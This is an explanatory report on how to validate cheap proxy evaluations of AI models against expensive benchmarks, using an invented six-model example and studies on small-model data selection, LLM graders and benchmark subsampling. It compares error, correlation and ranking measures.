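# How well a cheap evaluator predicts an expensive outcome: rank correlation, regression fit and decision accuracy compared

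## What a cheap evaluator is and what it is used to decide

In machine learning, a proxy evaluation is a cheap test that developers run in place of an expensive one, such as a benchmark that takes days, a full-size training run or a panel of human experts. Repeating the expensive test for every change would take too much time or money, so developers run the cheap one and assume that its result predicts the expensive result well enough. They can check this assumption with several statistics, including the average error of the predicted scores, R-squared, rank correlations such as Kendall's tau, and the share of pairwise comparisons that the cheap test gets right. These statistics can give conflicting results for the same cheap test because each measures a different kind of agreement between the two tests.

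In this report, the *proxy* is the cheap evaluator, and the *target score* is the result of the expensive evaluation, which developers want the proxy to predict. A *candidate* is one of the things being compared, such as a model, a training data set or a network design. Testing a proxy requires running both evaluations on the same candidates, and the two results for one candidate are its *paired scores*. The target score also contains measurement error, which a proxy that predicted it perfectly would reproduce.

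Teams use cheap evaluators to save money. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects that an AI agent (a language model that works in many steps and uses tools) has to fix. Running a frontier model on it once costs between $715 and $935, according to leaderboard figures collected in June 2026 for *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Thirty runs while adjusting an agent would cost more than $21,000. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) reports that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19, while a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, costs about $0.006 with the same model, so one task costs as much as roughly 200 questions.

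### Three cases

Suppose a developer has to choose which of several text collections to train a large language model on. Training a large model on each collection would show which is best, but it would be too expensive. The developer instead trains a small model on each and looks at which does best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 25 collections. In this example, the collections are the candidates, the small model's result is the proxy score, and the result the large model would reach is the target score.

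Such an experiment often differs from the full-scale one in more than size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes a proxy model (1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion), a proxy treatment (adding mathematical text in a short later round of training instead of in the main one) and a proxy outcome (the model's error in predicting text instead of its performance on tasks). One experiment can make all three substitutions, and if its prediction fails, the failure alone doesn't indicate which substitution caused it.

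Short questions can stand in for a long agent benchmark. The candidates are models, and the proxy score comes from reasoning, coding or instruction-following questions that a model answers in a single reply. The hope is that these questions already measure the abilities an agent needs to succeed. Other proxies run part of the benchmark itself. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) runs new agents only on tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop the agent partway, once a classifier trained on other agents' runs predicts the outcome with high confidence; this saves 13% to 26% of the steps. These savings are modest next to those from short questions, but the agent still does some of the work that the target score measures.

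Researchers can use an automatic grader in place of human graders. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, in which experts from the relevant occupation judge which of two or more pieces is better. Each comparison took the experts over an hour. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task and model over 220 tasks, which comes to about 2,000 hours of expert time per model if the experts judged every comparison separately. OpenAI therefore trained a model to do the judging. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five points below the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. The disagreement among experts makes their judgments a rather inconsistent standard for assessing the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues call the grader a proxy and do not treat it as a full substitute.

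### Five uses

Developers use proxy scores for different purposes, and a proxy that works well for one may be useless for another.

The most demanding use is **stating a score**, such as when a developer wants to report that a model would solve 62% of a benchmark's tasks, but hasn't run the benchmark. Mean absolute error directly measures how accurate such statements are, as the average distance between predicted and actual target scores in percentage points. R-squared measures how much better the predictions are than guessing the average score for every model.

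Often a cheap evaluator is needed only to order candidates, as on a leaderboard. The smallest case is a choice between an old version and a new one. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) studies this case, where someone has run part of a benchmark on two systems and needs a rule for deciding between them. Kendall's tau and decision accuracy measure how well a cheap evaluator orders candidates by counting how many pairs it puts in the right order.

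Ndzomga argues that most practical uses, such as model selection, choosing the software around a model, and leaderboards, require only a ranking. The argument is sound for these uses. But a ranking is not enough for a company that wants to know whether an agent will complete 80% of its tasks or 40%, because the agent could rank first in either case.

**Picking one winner** does not require a full ranking. If a developer is going to deploy a single agent, mistakes about seventh and eighth place do not matter. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) therefore tests only the agent its method selects under a cap on running costs. It checks whether that agent is within the cap and whether its accuracy is detectably different from that of the best rival within the cap. Top-one accuracy and regret both suit this use. Top-one accuracy is the share of selection decisions in which the proxy's first choice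 is truly the best candidate, and regret is the target score lost when it is not.

A more cautious developer uses the proxy for **making a shortlist** and spends the expensive evaluation on the few candidates that remain. Regret@k measures how far the best candidate in the proxy's top k falls short of the best overall. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a related figure, the share of the truly best models that also appear on a predicted shortlist of the same length. The median across benchmarks was 72.4% for the top 10% of models and 83.9% for the top 30%. Part of that rise is expected by chance, since a random list of 30% of the models would include 30% of the best ones on average, compared with 10% for a random list of 10%. Unlike regret@k, which is zero whenever the best model is on the list, this share counts every missing model equally.

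Using a shortlist may save little computation compared with a sensible guess. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) considers developers who have too little training text and must decide how many times to repeat it. They use small models to narrow down the options, then test only the remaining ones on a model of 520 million parameters. This would cut the computation for the large runs by 83% on biomedical texts and 75% on court decisions, or by 66% overall when the small runs are included. But simply training the large model with 8, 12 and 32 repetitions, without any small runs, reached the same lowest loss with about 5% more computation than the shortlist method. Only future users of the method would save computation, because the researchers had to complete all the large runs to check whether the shortlist was reliable. Those runs took about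 900 of the study's 1,075 GPU hours.

The last use is **checking whether a candidate meets a pass mark**. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. Properly establishing whether a model has reached a threshold may take laboratory studies and outside experts. Before every covered release, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it describes as proxies, and compares the results with preset performance levels. The natural measure is the share of candidates that the proxy puts on the wrong side of the mark, with false alarms and misses counted separately.

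False alarms and misses are counted separately because they rarely do equal harm. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though a high score on them does not establish that it has. OpenAI has also treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule this out. A test used for this purpose can produce many false alarms but very few misses. It can also have large errors far from the threshold, since an error of 20 points does not change the decision for a model 40 points below it.

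A proxy that predicted every target score exactly would serve all five uses. One that only got the whole order right would be enough for the ordering, the winner and the shortlist, but not for the scores or the pass mark. All available proxies are imperfect, and the one with the most accurate scores is not necessarily the best for the other uses, as a small example shows.

### The running example

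Developers have run six models, A to F, on a long agent benchmark and on three cheap proxies, P, Q and S. The numbers are invented, and all scores are percentages. Each proxy score is treated, without adjustment, as a prediction of the model's benchmark score.

| Candidate | Target score | Proxy P | Proxy Q | Proxy S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70 | 67 | 35 | 72 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 66 | 69 | 28 | 50 |
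| D | 50 | 50 | 27 | 55 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 26 | 60 |
| F | 30 | 30 | 25 | 40 |

The target scores of A, B and C are close together at the top, while those of D, E and F are lower and widely spaced. Mistakes among the top three are therefore easy to make but matter little, whereas confusing A with F is a large error.

P is the best proxy for estimating a model's score, because its numbers are all exact or close. With a pass mark of 65, it would also sort all six models correctly into pass and fail. But it puts the top three in reverse order. A developer who deployed the model with the highest P score would deploy C, the third best, and a shortlist of two would leave out A, the best.

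Q's scores look far less accurate than P's. Q gives the best model 35% when the truth is 70%, and at a pass mark of 65% it would fail all six models. But it ranks the six correctly, so it is a better choice than P for anyone who wants a ranking. S correctly puts A first but gets the middle of the ranking wrong, with E second and B fifth. For a developer who only ever deploys the top model, S did as well as Q here and better than P, though one correct pick out of six candidates may not be enough reason to trust S next time.

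So the question has no answer until the developer says what the proxy is for.

Real graders can differ in the same way. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven language models mark student projects that human teaching assistants had also marked, on a scale of 100 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants (0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but it missed their marks by 41 points on average, nearly always by being too harsh. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had marks for 50 of the 56 projects, missed by only 14 points but had a correlation of 0.46. Haiku 4.5 would therefore be much better for assigning final marks, while Opus 5.5 would probably be better for identifying the stronger projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on both measures, with the smallest average error of the seven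 (13.9 points) and a correlation of 0.69. With 56 projects, the gap between 0.69 and 0.74 is too small to mean much.

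## Collecting the scores against which the proxy is tested

Before collecting paired scores, a developer must decide what counts as the target score, whether to compare single items or whole candidates, which candidates to include, which of them can be used to develop the proxy, and how to prepare the candidates. A poor choice on any of these can make the proxy look better or worse than it is.

### Match the target to the real procedure

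The target score should come from the procedure that the developer will follow after the decision. At AI companies, one team typically picks the training data and another then tunes the training settings to suit it. Researchers who compare data sets, however, usually train on all of them with identical settings because this seems fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that this favours the data sets that those settings happen to suit. They define a data set's target score as the lowest loss (error in predicting text) that the large model reaches after its training settings are tuned to that data set.

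The researchers tested 23 data recipes (ways of assembling a training set). Ten were mixtures from The Pile, a large public text collection. Three were existing collections of web text, six mixed higher- and lower-quality web text in different proportions, and four applied stricter filters against repetitive documents. The proxies were small models with 70 to 125 million parameters, and the large models had 774 million and 1 billion. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the large model over six learning rates (how far the parameters move at each training step), four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. A full grid has 72 combinations per recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

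When the small models used standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between their ranking of the recipes and the tuned large model's ranking stayed below 0.75. At learning rates under 0.0001, it exceeded 0.92 for all three small models. Wang and colleagues recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than the standard one. Regret was also large at standard rates, where a team that took only the small models' top few recipes could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. In one comparison, slightly raising the small model's learning rate reversed the ranking of a data set and its more strictly filtered version.

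Their explanation starts from a single training step, which at learning rate η changes the validation loss by about −ηa + ½η²b. *a* measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that would reduce the validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose one data set has a = 3 and b = 40, and another has a = 2 and b = 10 (invented numbers). At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.028 and the second by about 0.020, so the first looks better. At η = 0.1, the reductions are 0.10 and 0.15, so the second looks better. With a tiny learning rate only *a* matters, and *a* ranks data sets almost identically in small and large models. When the researchers summed *a* over the first 2,000 training steps, the small and large models' rankings correlated above 0.98 at small learning rates.

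This explains why the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show that the ranking matches the one after full tuning, when the large model trains at a much higher rate. Both experiments and a theorem support that match. According to the theorem, training at a small enough learning rate preserves the order of two data sets by their best achievable loss. It applies to random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer, and it assumes noiseless labels, a very wide network and long training. It also requires a learning rate high enough for the network to come close to its best fit. The language-model proxies don't meet that condition, since Wang and colleagues note that tiny rates are too slow to train a model fully. For real language models, then, the evidence comes only from the experiments, which stop at 1 billion parameters and cover only training that uses each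 text once.

Wang and colleagues criticize *DataDecide*, among others, for training on all its data collections with one fixed configuration. The criticism is sound for a developer who will retune the large model, but a study with fixed settings is the better guide for someone who plans to use the same settings whatever the data.

### Choose the unit: single items or whole candidates

A proxy can rank the candidates perfectly while disagreeing with the expensive evaluation on most items, or rank them wrongly while agreeing on nearly all of them.

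Suppose the benchmark in the running example has 100 tasks, and P and Q are automatic graders that mark each task as solved or unsolved. The table shows one set of errors that would produce their scores. P wrongly fails three of A's tasks and wrongly passes three of C's. For Q, the table shows the worst case, in which it passes as many unsolved tasks as its totals allow.

| Candidate | Tasks solved | P's score | Tasks P marks wrongly | Q's score | Tasks Q marks wrongly |
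|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70 | 67 | 3 | 35 | 95 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 0 | 30 | 98 |
| C | 66 | 69 | 3 | 28 | 94 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 77 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 0 | 26 | 66 |
| F | 30 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 55 |

P is right on 594 of 600 items (99%) but reverses the order of the top three, because its six errors all raise C's score or lower A's, and their true scores are only four points apart. Q ranks all six correctly despite being right on only 115 items (19%), since its errors are spread throughout the items and don't change the order of the totals.

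Real graders are rarely so extreme, but a grader can agree poorly with people on individual items and still rank systems much as they do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. They measured item-level agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27, but its ranking of the nine chatbots had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the ranking from human votes, meaning it put 2 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored low on both measures, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 15 wrong pairs.

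Haiku's kappa is probably low partly because a single vote reflects one user's taste, and such differences cancel out over many votes. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 chatbot pairs with a clear gap, while eight of those pairs took 50 or more human votes. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models compared with the human voters, and its errors did not cancel out. On 16 of the 23 pairs, even the largest samples of its verdicts, up to 100 per pair, did not reliably reproduce the human preference.

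Item-level and candidate-level agreement are also calculated differently. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives both formulas for several models that respond to the same prompts. Item-level agreement is the correlation across models on each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Candidate-level agreement is a single correlation between the two evaluations' lists of average scores for each model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists two further options for item scores, correlating them within each system or pooling them all. Pooling can make a proxy look better than it is, because if both evaluations give high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, the pooled correlation will be high even if the proxy's scores don't distinguish one model from another.

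Proxies tend to look better at the candidate level than at the item level. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures of text quality, cites earlier work in which the measures did better on whole systems than on single sentences. Item-level agreement is the right test for a teacher who wants to mark individual essays, and candidate-level agreement is the right test for choosing a model. The 66% agreement between OpenAI's GDPval grader and human experts is an item-level figure, so it doesn't establish how well the grader would rank models. Candidate-level tests also have far less data than they seem to. Han and Kim had 4,000 judged pairs of answers but only nine chatbots to rank.

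### Include the close competitors

A validation study of proxy P would find every pair in the right order if it used models A, D, E and F, but every pair in the wrong order if it used A, B and C. Someone choosing between strong agents needs the study on A, B and C.

The published figures show the same effect, but it is smaller. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tests a method that fills in a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. The method correctly ordered 88.0% of model pairs that were at least two points apart and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. Neither figure includes pairs closer than two points, which are common at the top of a leaderboard.

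The recipes in Wang and colleagues' study raise a similar doubt. Their main measure was loss on The Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes consisted of text from The Pile. In 130 of the 253 pairs, one recipe came from The Pile and the other did not, which probably made them easier to rank than pairs that differed only in the strength of a filter. Predictions from small models trained at standard learning rates were much less accurate on the same pairs, so the advantage of small learning rates still holds. But a team choosing between nearly identical recipes should not expect a correlation as high as 0.92.

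Candidates should also resemble future ones. Song and colleagues, who predict agent benchmark scores from short questions, warn that the prediction error may grow for models with a new architecture or training style, and they advise refreshing the set of models periodically. Their 14 models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose developers have since released newer generations. If the decision depends on a pass mark, the study needs candidates just above and just below it, because those are the ones a proxy is likely to put on the wrong side.

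### Keep fitting and testing apart

Many proxies have to learn from paired scores before they can predict anything. If the same candidates then serve as the test, the proxy has already seen the answers. Leave-one-out testing avoids this without wasting scarce data. Song and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Set aside one of the 14 models, together with its agent benchmark score.
2. Using only the other 13, choose the 100 short questions that best predict benchmark scores.
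3. Using the same 13, fit a regression from the answers on those questions to the benchmark score.
4. Apply the regression to the answers of the model set aside, and record the prediction.
5. Return that model, set aside the next, and start again from step 2, until all 14 have a prediction.

The average error of these predictions was 3.8 percentage points over four agent benchmarks.

The precaution makes a large difference for proxy Q in the running example. Q's scores are far too low, but a developer could try to correct them by fitting a straight line that converts Q scores into benchmark scores. A line fitted to all six models misses their true scores by 8 points on average. Under leave-one-out testing, the average error rises to 16 points. Most of the increase comes from A, whose true score is 70%. The line fitted to all six models predicts 78% for A, but the line fitted to the other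 five predicts 114%, which is impossible. The first prediction is closer because A's own score was used to fit the line.

Leave-one-out predictions can misrank candidates because each prediction comes from a different fitted line. Q correctly ranks E above F, but the held-out predictions are 46% for E and 47% for F, which would reverse their order. It is safer to compare the held-out candidate with the others under the same fitted rule. Song and colleagues do this for their pairwise predictions, using a separate regression to predict the winner of each pair involving the held-out model.

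Developers are most likely to skip step 2, choosing the questions once with all the models and holding a model out only when fitting the regression. The 19 sets of short questions that Song and colleagues drew on contain nearly 60,000 questions. If 14 models answered all of them by coin flip, the chance that the seven best models got a given question right and the seven worst got it wrong would be 1 in 16,384, so about four questions would separate the two halves perfectly. A selection based on all 14 models would pick those questions, and they would seem to predict every "held-out" model because each had helped to select them, but they would be useless for predicting a fifteenth model.

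Any other choice that depends on the paired scores, such as how strongly to penalise complicated regressions or which of ten proxies to keep, can cause the same leak. The developer has to make these choices within each round or test the proxy on further candidates that weren't used to make them.

Leave-one-out testing can still overstate a proxy's accuracy when candidates are related. Eleven of Song and colleagues' 14 models shared a developer with at least one other model in the set, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did. When one of these two is left out, the other still helps to determine which questions are chosen. This is a fair test of how well the proxy predicts the next version of a familiar model, but its accuracy on models from new companies is better tested by leaving out all of one developer's models at a time.

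Other studies hold out more than one model at a time. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) splits its models into four groups and tests on each group in turn, after fitting on the remaining 75%. This requires only four fits, but each uses fewer models. *EvalBuilder* (2026) studies benchmarks built by language models, and withholds some models' scores and outputs from the builder. It reports accuracy for pairs of visible models separately from pairs with at least one withheld model. A large gap between the two would suggest that the benchmark works mainly for the models used to build it.

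### Decide how to prepare the candidates

One model may outscore another on a benchmark because it is more capable, or because its training included more material like the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed correcting for this by fine-tuning all the models (training them a little further) on the same data for the task before comparing them.

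In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each one for five passes over the data at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then ranked the models on each benchmark, with and without fine-tuning, and compared the rankings.

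Fine-tuning the models before testing raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. In the first version of the study, from July 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for every model and found a rise from 0.51 to 0.74, so the main result does not depend on tuning the learning rate for each model.

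Fine-tuning models before testing improves agreement between rankings, but whether to do it depends on how the model will be used. Fine-tuned scores measure what a model can reach after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. They recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use as it is. A company that will adapt the model to its own documents should therefore compare fine-tuned candidates. If it will use the model as released, it should test it that way, even if the rankings agree less well, because fine-tuning would remove differences that its users will notice.

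The 0.76 also comes from models that are easy to tell apart. They ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning, a single underlying factor that rises with training compute accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores. Much of the agreement may reflect larger models doing better on all tasks, so the 0.76 is weaker evidence about how well the proxy compares two models of similar size.

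Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning, and compared that ranking with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For base models, which have had only the initial training on text, the average tau was 0.78, so this single measurement ranked them about as well as another benchmark would. For models that had also been trained to follow instructions, it was 0.51, since that training tends to improve benchmark results while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Validating the proxy on base models alone would therefore overstate how well it works for choosing among chatbots.

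Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of compute, many benchmarks come without training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no training set. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then applies reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, which are also the final test. On two mathematics benchmarks, the method brought the rankings closer together, much as ordinary fine-tuning did. It still requires access to the model's parameters, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface will usually have to compare it as released.

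## Absolute error: how far off the predicted scores are

With paired scores in hand, the simplest check is to subtract each target score from the proxy's prediction. If pᵢ is the prediction for candidate i and yᵢ is its target score, the error is eᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ. Proxy S predicts 60% for model E, which really scores 40%, so the error is +20 points. For B it predicts 45% instead of 68%, an error of −23. Researchers usually summarise such errors over all n candidates in one of these ways:

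- mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|
- root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ eᵢ²]
- mean relative error: MRE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ| / yᵢ
- signed bias: (1/n) Σ eᵢ

The predictions from S miss the six models' target scores by 2, 23, 16, 5, 20 and 10 points. These errors add up to 76, so the MAE for S is 12.7 points. The last row of the table shows the error if a developer ignores the proxies and predicts 54%, the average target score, for every model.

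| Prediction | MAE (points) | RMSE (points) | Mean relative error | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proxy P | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5% | 0.0 |
| Proxy Q | 25.5 | 28.5 | 43.5% | −25.5 |
| Proxy S | 12.7 | 14.8 | 25.7% | −0.3 |
| 54% for every model | 14.0 | 15.2 | 30.8% | 0.0 |

RMSE squares each error, so one error of 20 points counts as much as four errors of 10, whereas in the MAE it counts as much as two. RMSE is the better choice where a single large error does disproportionate harm. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* instead reports the median error, because a few large errors would dominate the mean. The median was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions were off by more than that, possibly by much more.

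Relative error depends heavily on low scores. A miss of 2 points is 4% of a score of 50 but 100% of a score of 2. The choice between relative and absolute error can therefore change practical advice. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* also searched for the ten benchmarks that best predict all the others. The search picked both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two reasoning tests with very low scores in the data, when it minimised percentage error, but only ARC-AGI-1 of the two when it minimised error in points.

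Signed bias shows the direction of the errors, which matters for a pass mark because a proxy that scores too high passes candidates that should fail. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. S has almost no bias and is still off by 12.7 points on average. Errors can also cancel within a single model's score. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) chooses small sets of prompts to stand in for 35 benchmarks covering five kinds of ability. If a model scores 60% on both coding and mathematics, and the small set puts it at 75% and 45%, the overall average is still 60%, though each estimate is off by 15 points. The paper therefore reports the error for each ability as well as the overall error.

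### When to use it

MAE is the right measure when someone will use the predicted number itself, in a report or a plan. Suppose a company plans to have staff redo every task that an agent fails. If the agent attempts 1,000 tasks a month, the company will plan for ten tasks too many or too few for each percentage point of error in the predicted success rate. MAE suits this case because it also increases in proportion to the size of each error.

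MAE gives only a rough idea of how much margin to leave around a pass mark. P sorts all six models correctly when the pass mark is 65%, but at 68% it would wrongly fail A and wrongly pass C, even though its MAE is 1.0 in both cases.

All these measures need a proxy expressed in the target's units. Subtracting a small model's loss from a large model's benchmark score, for example, would be meaningless. Even two percentages can be incompatible, since answering 80% of some short questions correctly doesn't imply that a model will complete 80% of an agent benchmark. In such cases developers first convert the proxy score into a predicted target score, usually with a regression fitted to other candidates. The MAE then measures the combined error of the proxy and the conversion.

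### What to compare the error with

S's MAE of 12.7 points is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a prediction made with no proxy. The usual baseline predicts the mean target score for every candidate. In the running example its MAE is 14.0, so S removes only about a tenth of the error, and Q does much worse than the baseline. The 14.0 is slightly too low because the mean includes the model being predicted. Predicting each model from the mean of the other five gives 16.8, which is the fair comparison for a proxy also tested on held-out models.

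The baseline varies widely between benchmarks. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, report it for four tests in HELM-Lite, a public collection of language-model benchmarks. Using the average score of other models as the prediction gives an error of 4.9 points on WMT-14 (translation), 9.3 on LegalBench (legal reasoning), 13.1 on MedQA (medical exam questions) and 23.4 on MATH. A proxy with an MAE of 5 points would be no better than the baseline on WMT-14, but on MATH it would cut the baseline error by nearly four-fifths.

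Beating the mean is still not enough for a developer who has to choose between candidates. That depends on the gaps between them. For two candidates i and j,

predicted gap = true gap + (eᵢ − eⱼ).

A truly leads C by 4 points, but P scores A 3 points too low and C 3 points too high. The predicted gap is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so P picks C. If A led by 20 points, the same errors would leave a predicted lead of 14. An error of 3 points is therefore small when the candidates differ by 20 points, but too large for the predictions to be useful when they differ by 2. Since MAE is an average, individual errors can be larger than 3, so a gap of 6 points does not guarantee the right order.

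Real predictions follow this pattern. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports 92.1% accuracy on pairs at least five points apart and 83.8% on all pairs. This test was somewhat easier than comparing two predictions, because in some pairs one of the two scores was real.

A low MAE can even be a sign that the candidates are hard to tell apart. The same study found larger errors on benchmarks where models' scores were more spread out. If all models score between 70% and 74%, any prediction in that range will be within 4 points of the actual score, but that accuracy doesn't help anyone choose between the models.

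### A constant bias

If P's scores were all 20 points lower, its MAE would rise from 1.0 to 20.0, worse than predicting the mean, but its ranking would not change. This is because eᵢ − eⱼ, in the formula for the predicted gap, is zero when both candidates have the same error. Claude Opus 5.5, the harsh grader in Alexander's comparison, is a real example close to this.

A constant bias is easy to correct if there are paired scores to estimate it from. Adding 20 points to every P score would remove all of P's error. Adding 25.5 points, Q's average shortfall, to every Q score still leaves an MAE of 11.5, or 13.8 if each model's correction is estimated only from the other five. The remaining error arises because Q's scores span 10 points while the true scores span 40. A straight-line fit would stretch Q's scores as well as shift them.

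Bias can change the ranking unless it is the same for every model. If a grader takes 20 points off one company's models and none off another's, and each company has half the models, the average bias is 10 points. Subtracting that average would leave every model's score 10 points off and would not correct the ranking.

### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Three studies from 2026 predict benchmark scores from a fraction of the questions. Their errors are not directly comparable because the studies differ in how many questions they use and in what they predict.

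In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used results from 448 models on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In their main comparison, they used 30 models to choose 10% of each benchmark's questions and tested the predicted scores on the remaining models, repeating this with five random splits. Their method picks questions one at a time, favouring those that are informative about the full score and overlap little with questions already chosen. It then predicts the full score with kernel ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression gives each question a weight and penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when there are more questions than models. Their kernel version also includes information about pairs of questions, such as whether a model got both right.

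The MAE was 1.54 points and the RMSE 1.93. Bowyer and colleagues compared their method with other ways of shortening a benchmark, but not with predicting the mean. The simplest alternative, the average score on a random 10% of the questions, had an MAE of 2.80. Kendall's tau was 0.835 for their method and 0.770 for the random sample, so about 8% and 12% of pairs of models, respectively, were in the wrong order. These rankings show that the predictions contain information beyond the mean, since predicting the mean would give every model the same score.

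The 1.54 is an average over the seven benchmarks, with more weight on those where models' scores are close together, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate the result. Also, 10% of a benchmark can still be a lot of questions. For MMLU-Pro, one of the seven, it is about 1,200.

Lower error did not always bring a better ranking. One rival method averaged results on a random sample of questions, then adjusted that average using predicted answers to the rest. The adjustment cut the MAE from 2.80 to 2.38 but left tau at 0.770. Bowyer and colleagues also tried averaging each model's results on the questions their own method had chosen, without regression. Tau was 0.825, against 0.822 with kernel ridge regression. The chosen questions are mostly of medium difficulty, so a model's average on them may not be close to its full score, but these averages rank the models just as well.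 The regression is therefore useful for estimating scores but adds little to the ranking.

The regression tends to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest. These errors partly cancel in the signed bias. It is also much less accurate on models stronger than those used to fit it.

Helm and colleagues need far fewer questions because they use the stored answers of earlier models. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then place the models on a map where those with similar answers are close together. A linear regression predicts a model's full score from its position on the map. The new model's answers don't have to be graded, which is useful where grading is expensive. For each test, they left out a whole family of models, such as all versions of Llama, and predicted its scores from the results of up to 95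 models, using 1,024 random sets of questions.

The table gives the MAE in points. The "sample" columns show the new model's own average score on the same number of questions.

| Benchmark | Predicting the mean | Sample, 16 questions | Stored answers, 16 questions | Sample, 64 questions | Stored answers, 64 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LegalBench | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| MedQA | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
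| WMT-14 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

With 16 questions, using stored answers roughly halved the error on LegalBench and WMT-14. On MATH, it did not reduce the error at 16 questions and increased it at 64. Helm and colleagues also combine the prediction from stored answers with the one from the sample, giving the sample more weight as the number of questions grows. This lowers the MATH error at 64 questions to 6.1, still well above the 3.9 from the sample alone.

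They say that their approach can cut the number of questions more than tenfold. On LegalBench, one question with stored answers gives a smaller error (9.0 points) than an ordinary sample of 16 questions (9.6). But predicting the mean gives 9.3 without any questions, so both results are close to worthless. At a useful level of accuracy, the saving on LegalBench is only about fourfold, since 16 questions with stored answers do about as well as an ordinary sample of 64.

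Helm and colleagues tested item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty. On WMT-14, it had an error of 12.8 points with 64 questions, more than twice that of the baseline, which predicts the mean. This may be because the version they used assumes that answers are right or wrong, whereas translations receive partial credit. Their main results are all absolute errors, with no measure of ranking.

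The hardest prediction task is in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, by Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026). They tried to predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks from its answers to questions in 16 other tasks. Their data cover 65 models and 109,564 questions. In each of 20 random splits, they used 55 models to fit an item response model, which describes each model by several abilities, and tested it on the other 10. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the new model's abilities and picks the next question to make the predictions as certain as possible.

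The MAE was under 7 points after 16 questions and under 6 after 128. Krumdick and colleagues also adjusted the method to pick questions that need little text more often, which cut the text required to reach an MAE of 7 points from 141,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 22,000.

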